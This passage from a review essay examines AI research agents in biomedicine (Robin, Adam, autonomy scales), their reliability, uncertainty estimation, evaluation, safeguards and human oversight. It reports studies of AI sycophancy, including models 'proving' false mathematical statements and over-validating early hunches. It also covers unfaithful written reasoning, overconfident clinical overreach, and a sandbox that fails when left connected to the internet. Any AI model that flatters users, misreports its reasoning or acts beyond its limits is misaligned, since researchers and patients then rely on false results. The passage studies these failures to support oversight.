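Robin, built at the research organisation FutureHouse, has almost the opposite profile. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) prompted the system with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms to study, and chose to focus on helping certain cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear debris. It then reviewed about 400 papers on this process and on existing treatments, and ranked 30 drug candidates.

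Human researchers ran the experiments, first testing five candidates from the top of the ranking. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because these were available. They uploaded the data for Robin to analyse. One of the drugs that worked was Y-27632, which blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin then proposed an experiment on gene activity, which the researchers ran, and a second round of drugs, ten of which they tested. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, already approved in Japan for glaucoma.

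Ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis, but only 1.75-fold in a human analysis. Both results favour the drug, but a fourfold difference in the size of the effect is a serious problem in a step that Robin was meant to automate. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis agent depends heavily on expert prompts to give reliable results.

In the 2025 preprint, Robin's developers called it the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new drug candidate within a repeated cycle of laboratory experiments. This overstates Robin's autonomy, since people did the laboratory part of the validation. The developers were more careful in the version *Nature* published in May 2026. In its abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026) reprints, they claim full automation only for hypothesis generation and data analysis.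 Nature Asia reported that the teams behind Robin and Google's Co-Scientist both emphasised that a scientist would always be in the loop.

Robin's hypotheses look like Level 2 on the *Cell* paper's scale. Its literature search found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps these cells clear debris, and trying a related drug is an explicit continuation of that result. But Robin only outlines experiments, which people must turn into detailed protocols, and it doesn't operate any equipment. It therefore rates Level 1 at best, both for experiments and overall.

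Robin did much of the planning and people did the bench work. This division does not match any row of the table, because at every level above 0 the agent carries out the tasks. King's Level 2 fits much better because it covers systems that propose hypotheses and experiments but rely on people to select among them and pass information along.

Adam and Robin are thus both at Level 1 on the *Cell* paper's scale, although Adam could run experiments on one narrow kind of hypothesis, while Robin could search the literature on a whole disease but not run experiments. Publishing separate grades for the three areas would be more informative, along with a statement of who chose, approved and carried out the experiments.

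### How often the loop closes

Few systems combine Adam's physical independence with Robin's breadth. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, lists only nine systems in its sample that close the loop from hypothesis to test and back. Seven of them rely on a mechanical check or one that a computer can run, such as executing code. The evidence for another is only its developers' own claim. Physical experiments validated the loop of just one, CAMEO, a 2020 materials-science system that did not use an LLM.

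Zitnik's group takes a similar view of biomedicine in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review it announced in August 2026. The review credits several AI scientists with findings that laboratories later confirmed, but it calls the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal". A few confirmed findings show that a system can produce a good idea, but not how often it does so or whether it learns from the ideas that fail.

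In mathematics and program search, where candidates are easy to check, methods that generate and score huge numbers of them have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. According to the review, agents would have to learn from sparse, late and noisy feedback while reasoning over days to months to make comparable progress in biology.

The review envisages AI continuously comparing hypotheses with incoming results and recording which hypothesis led to which result, while scientists choose the experiments. On the 2024 scale, the agent starts choosing tasks at Level 2. The agents envisaged in the review would therefore be far more capable than those of 2024 but would leave one of the main decisions to people, a combination that is hard to place on the group's own scale.

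## Reliability, safety and human oversight

How much of the work people should do themselves depends on how often agents make mistakes and whether anyone notices. Gao and colleagues list the main failures as hallucination (stating false things as fact), reasoning errors, systematic biases, and plans that fail once they involve tools and laboratory equipment. Agents are often overconfident in this flawed output, and rewording a question can change their answer. When several agents work together, small errors can also grow as one step builds on another.

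### Why the failures happen

Gao and colleagues trace several of these failures to next-token training, which rewards a model for matching the text it has seen. Its performance then depends on how common the input, output and task were in that text. It therefore handles a question about a famous gene in textbook language better than an oddly phrased question about an obscure one. This is a problem for discovery because a new hypothesis is likely to be improbable text. It may also explain why prompting with worked examples and reasoning steps helps, since these make a task look more familiar.

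The explanation fits sensitivity to wording better than failed laboratory plans, which Gao and colleagues attribute partly to a poor grasp of physical interactions and long sequences of actions. A robot that wrongly registers a successful step as a failure may repeat it until the procedure stalls. Later training can also add faults. Training on human feedback can make a model more persuasive while it repeats the user's false beliefs, and fine-tuning on new data can weaken its earlier alignment.

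In *Nature*'s *AI chatbots are sycophants* (2025), Zitnik said that models in her group's multi-agent systems "seem to over-validate early hunches" and repeat the wording of the prompt, both with people and with each other. To counter this, her team has one agent propose ideas and another act as a sceptic. The article also describes a test in which researchers slipped errors into 504 competition mathematics problems and asked four LLMs for proofs. GPT-5 "proved" the false statements 29% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time. Asking the models to check the statement first helped only partly, cutting DeepSeek's sycophantic answers by 34%.

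Small error rates compound over a long task. Suppose each step an agent takes has a 95% chance of success, and failures are independent. The chance that ten steps all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and for twenty steps it is 36%. If a checker catches and repairs half the errors at each step, the chance for ten steps rises to 78%. Real failures are not independent, since one wrong assumption at the start can spoil everything after it. Gao and colleagues suggest that an evaluation agent could reason backwards from a bad result to the original mistake, but somebody first has to recognise that the result is bad.

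### Whether agents know what they don't know

The proposed AI scientist needs agents that can estimate their own uncertainty. The hypothesis agent uses these estimates to decide what to learn next, and high uncertainty can trigger a safety measure, such as stopping early or calling in a person. Yet Gao and colleagues write that foundation models "cannot reason about the uncertainty associated with their outputs". If that is right, the design depends on an ability that foundation models lack.

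"Empowering biomedical discovery with AI agents" criticizes the available ways to estimate a model's uncertainty. One is to prompt the model several times and see how often it gives the same answer. But this measures the model's distribution of answers, which may be biased, so a model that is consistently wrong will look certain. It also ignores other settings of the model's weights that would fit the training data equally well and might give different answers.

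Conformal prediction is another way to estimate a model's uncertainty. Developers run the model on cases with known answers and set a cutoff for which candidate answers to keep, so that the right one is among them, say, 95% of the time. They then apply the same cutoff to new cases. The guarantee holds only if the new cases resemble the old ones, and Gao and colleagues cite criticism of the method's sensitivity to its statistical assumptions and of how it calibrates confidence levels. They add that no technique has become standard, partly because it is hard to judge whether an uncertainty estimate is good.

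Later work from Zitnik's group suggests that the blanket claim about foundation models was too strong, though the worry behind it was sound. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, each with information missing. For most of the problems, they could calculate the smallest number of facts that would always settle the answer. For instance, to identify a swimming animal that could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, it is enough to know three facts about it, namely whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

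On the logic problems, models incorrectly answered that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated how many they needed more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time, or the right three more than 20%, and telling them how many facts they needed helped only modestly. Models could solve the problems once they had the facts, so the weakness was in requesting them.

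A poor first question did less damage than giving up early. For 12 of 14 models, following a wrong first question with a useful one led to enough information almost as often as starting with a useful question (within five percentage points). In the medical problems, the order of the questions also affected the final answer, even when the model asked for everything it needed. Huang and colleagues count every question equally, which favors the models, because in a laboratory one question may take a database query and the next a six-month animal study.

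Newer models do not necessarily do better. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer-treatment decisions and found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were the most decisive and the least safe. About 84% of the questions based on clinical guidelines required the model to ask for more information before acting. In one comparison, decisions to stop and ask for evidence fell from 155 to 4, while unsafe overreach rose from 56 cases to 158.

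Estimating the uncertainty outside the model may work better. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, a 2026 method that builds on conformal prediction. When a patient's prediction is strong enough to act on, the method accepts it, keeping the expected share of errors among accepted predictions below a chosen limit, such as 5%. For other patients, it gives a set of possible diagnoses and defers the decision for expert review or further tests. It calibrates those sets only on past cases that it would also have deferred, because deferred cases are harder than average.

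Standard conformal prediction can meet its target across all patients even when errors are concentrated among those whom doctors treat. In a test that predicted a mutation in brain tumours, 9.6% of the positive calls selected by the standard method were wrong, compared with 4.6% for StratCP. In another test, which selected glioma patients likely to survive at least 18 months, 95.4% of StratCP's selections were correct, compared with 77.7% for a simple threshold on the model's top prediction.

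This partly resolves the contradiction in the 2024 paper, since a system can have a usable estimate of uncertainty even if its LLM cannot produce one. But StratCP needs expert-labelled cases from the setting where doctors will use it. Many such cases exist for diagnosis, but not for hypotheses about unstudied mechanisms. A laboratory could calibrate on its own past hypotheses, though these would be least similar to its boldest new ones.

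### What accuracy scores miss

Evaluating an agent is harder than scoring its answers. Gao and colleagues point out that companies may update a model without telling users, which can change the agent's behavior and make earlier results impossible to reproduce. They ask for change logs and version control. Agents also learn from fixed datasets, while biological systems keep changing through mutation and evolution. Laboratories use different cell lines, doses and timings, so there is often no standard protocol to compare an agent's plan with.

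Zitnik's group raised another problem in BioMirage, an October 2026 project. A model can give the right answer without using the biological data, and better record-keeping would not fix this. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) tested six models that combine an LLM with data on DNA, proteins or cells. In several of them, an adaptor passes the output of a biological model to the LLM, which is the design that the *Cell* paper recommends for perception.

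They scrambled one input while keeping the others fixed, and also paired the data from one gene, protein or cell with the text about another to see which determined the model's output. BioReason, which predicts disease from DNA and text about genes and pathways, scored 84.7% with both real and shuffled DNA, although 7% of its individual answers changed. When the DNA and the text conflicted, its answers matched the text in 97.9% of cases. BioReason-Pro, which predicts what proteins do, matched another model's written predictions in 99.7% of conflicts. The other four models used their biological inputs. Prot2Text-V2's output, for example, matched the protein's sequence rather than a conflicting name 97% of the time.

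To check whether the neglected data had anything to add, Fang and colleagues trained very simple classifiers on the same representations that the LLMs received. For DNA, the classifier reached 73.5% accuracy on 165 selected questions, compared with 70.8% from text alone, and questions about a single gene drove the improvement. The evidence that these models leave useful information unused is stronger for proteins, though still weak for some properties. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.898 at detecting DNA-binding proteins, compared with 0.736 for BioReason-Pro, but BioReason-Pro was slightly ahead on enzyme activity.

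Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of both models without making them rely more on the biological data. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, although Gao and colleagues had hoped that reasoning in plain language would help scientists understand what agents do. One version of BioReason named the same DNA change, T to C, in all 145 test cases, even when the researchers shuffled the sequence. After extra training to identify the changed bases, the model was correct 69.1% of the time on genomes it had seen but only 14.8% on new ones, where always guessing the most common change would give 11.1%.

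MedLog addresses the record-keeping problem. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard record for every use of a medical AI model. Its nine fields cover the event's header, the model and its version, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The internal artifacts can include discussions between agents. The group tried it in four places:

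| Place | Use of AI | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warnings of deterioration in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Monitoring tetanus with wearable sensors | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Reporting on the quality of sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicting whether patients will attend | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

In Bern, staff had complained that alarms clustered just after admission, and the records confirmed this, with 16.5% coming in the first hour. The team stopped sending first-hour alarms to doctors. The records also showed a fault that nobody could see at the bedside, which was that the predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory test grew older, even for patients who were about to deteriorate. In New York, predictions got worse during severe weather.

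Accuracy on a fixed test set would not have revealed either fault. However, none of the four systems was a research agent. A log also helps only after the event, so it would be most useful for finding slow, repeated errors and least useful against a single dangerous action.

### Dangers and safeguards

Gao and colleagues worry about neglect as well as malice. Poor maintenance or a malfunction could contaminate a safe procedure and produce something harmful. A capable system that misread a request, or did not know laboratory safety rules, could do serious damage in a well-stocked facility. They propose a range of safeguards, which match the dangers roughly as follows:

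| Danger | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| Unsafe laboratory actions | Restrict what agents can do; check plans before running them; let agents fail and learn in sandboxes (isolated test environments) |
| Neglect, malfunctions and spreading errors | Self-checks by agents; separately trained models that detect anomalies and unfamiliar data |
| Deliberate misuse | Training and licensing; compulsory safety and ethics checks |
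| False or unsupported claims | References that people can trace |
| Overreliance and loss of expertise | Human review; continued training of scientists |
| Work moving to countries with weak rules | Expert committees to define standards; agreement in the broadest possible international bodies |

Gao and colleagues write that restricting an agent's actions in the early stages would work by "eliminating the chance of catastrophic risk". That would be true only if no combination of the permitted actions could cause a catastrophe, the restriction never failed, and people never acted on a dangerous suggestion from the agent. An agent with no access to equipment can still give bad advice, and they also say that conversations between agents may affect scientists who rely on them. Restriction is still worthwhile because it can greatly reduce the risk.

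Developers must also translate the restriction accurately into software. Gao and colleagues note that developers have spent more effort teaching robots what to do than what not to do. One solution uses a module that turns a written prohibition into a formal constraint, which must be loose enough for the robot to work but strict enough to stop it from breaking the rule. Gao and colleagues consider LLM-written robot code less reliable for this purpose than operations that engineers can verify against an industrial safety standard.

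A sandbox can fail if developers tell an agent that it is in a simulation but accidentally leave the test connected to the internet, because the agent's actions could then reach real systems. A biological sandbox would need physical barriers as well as a statement to the agent that it is in a sandbox.

Traceable references are useful, but an agent can cite a real paper that does not support its claim. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a review by Sangzin Ahn, describes a cancer-treatment agent tested on 20 fictional patients. Only 194 of the agent's 257 references (75.5%) matched the claims they accompanied. Six of 245 parts of its answers were potentially harmful.

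### How closely people should supervise

In the self-driving laboratory, scientists set the direction but do not oversee each step. Gao and colleagues write in their discussion of risks that the absence of close human supervision "removes a critical auditing layer", but they do not fully reconcile this concern with the laboratory's limited oversight.

Having a person approve every experiment would be safer but would sacrifice much of the speed that makes such a laboratory attractive. Adam, the yeast robot, could start about 1,000 experiments a day, and a person who spent one minute reviewing each would need almost 17 hours. It would be more practical for people to approve a class of experiments in advance, with fixed materials and limits, and for the system to stop before going outside them. This gives up step-by-step oversight only where a mistake would have minor consequences. It still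 depends on somebody setting the limits well, and Gao and colleagues leave future committees to decide how much oversight is necessary.

Ahn offers a more usable rule, which is that agents need more evidence and oversight the more they can do. An agent that summarises papers may need only citation checks and expert review, while one that works in a laboratory needs biosafety controls, approval before it acts, and a full record of where its materials and results came from. Ahn also distinguishes an agent that proposes the next experimental condition from one that can buy reagents or operate equipment, even if both run on the same LLM. For safety, this is a better guide than the four levels, which grade agents by how creative their hypotheses are and not by what they are allowed to do.

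Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who develops AI agents for gene editing, takes the stricter view that humans should lead throughout. This view fits Level 1 or 2 more easily than a self-driving laboratory, although humans can lead a project without approving every step.

In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, the ethicists Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) doubt that putting a person in charge is enough. They describe a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can hold the machine accountable, but a person who lacked training or could not understand the agent's work is not fully responsible either. They suggest that teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to answer for the work. However, a guarantor who cannot follow the analysis is unlikely to catch an error before something goes wrong.

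Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, warn that AI systems reviewing each other could reinforce their shared biases. They also point out that research ethics treats honest mistakes differently from fabrication. Nobody can prove that an AI system intended to deceive, so people could excuse every false result it produces as an honest mistake.

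Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, object to calling these systems scientists. They argue that science depends on people who understand and accept its moral obligations, and that current agents do neither. The people who use agents must therefore oversee them, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the results. Gao and colleagues want people to scrutinise agents "as scientists", with peer review and tests of reproducibility. The practical demands are similar, but Resnik and colleagues would treat an unreliable agent like a faulty fuel pump, to be repaired or replaced, and hold its user responsible.

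People responsible for an agent's work need the skill to check it. Gao and colleagues warn that reliance on agents could reduce human expertise and lead to inadequate oversight. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik propose not fully automating some entry-level work, such as experiments to identify protein interactions, so that trainees learn to do it. This would sacrifice some efficiency now for better supervision later. Direct evidence that using AI erodes skill is limited. Ahn cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. The survey relied on people's accounts of their own thinking and did not follow them over time, so it cannot show whether using AI had reduced their skill.
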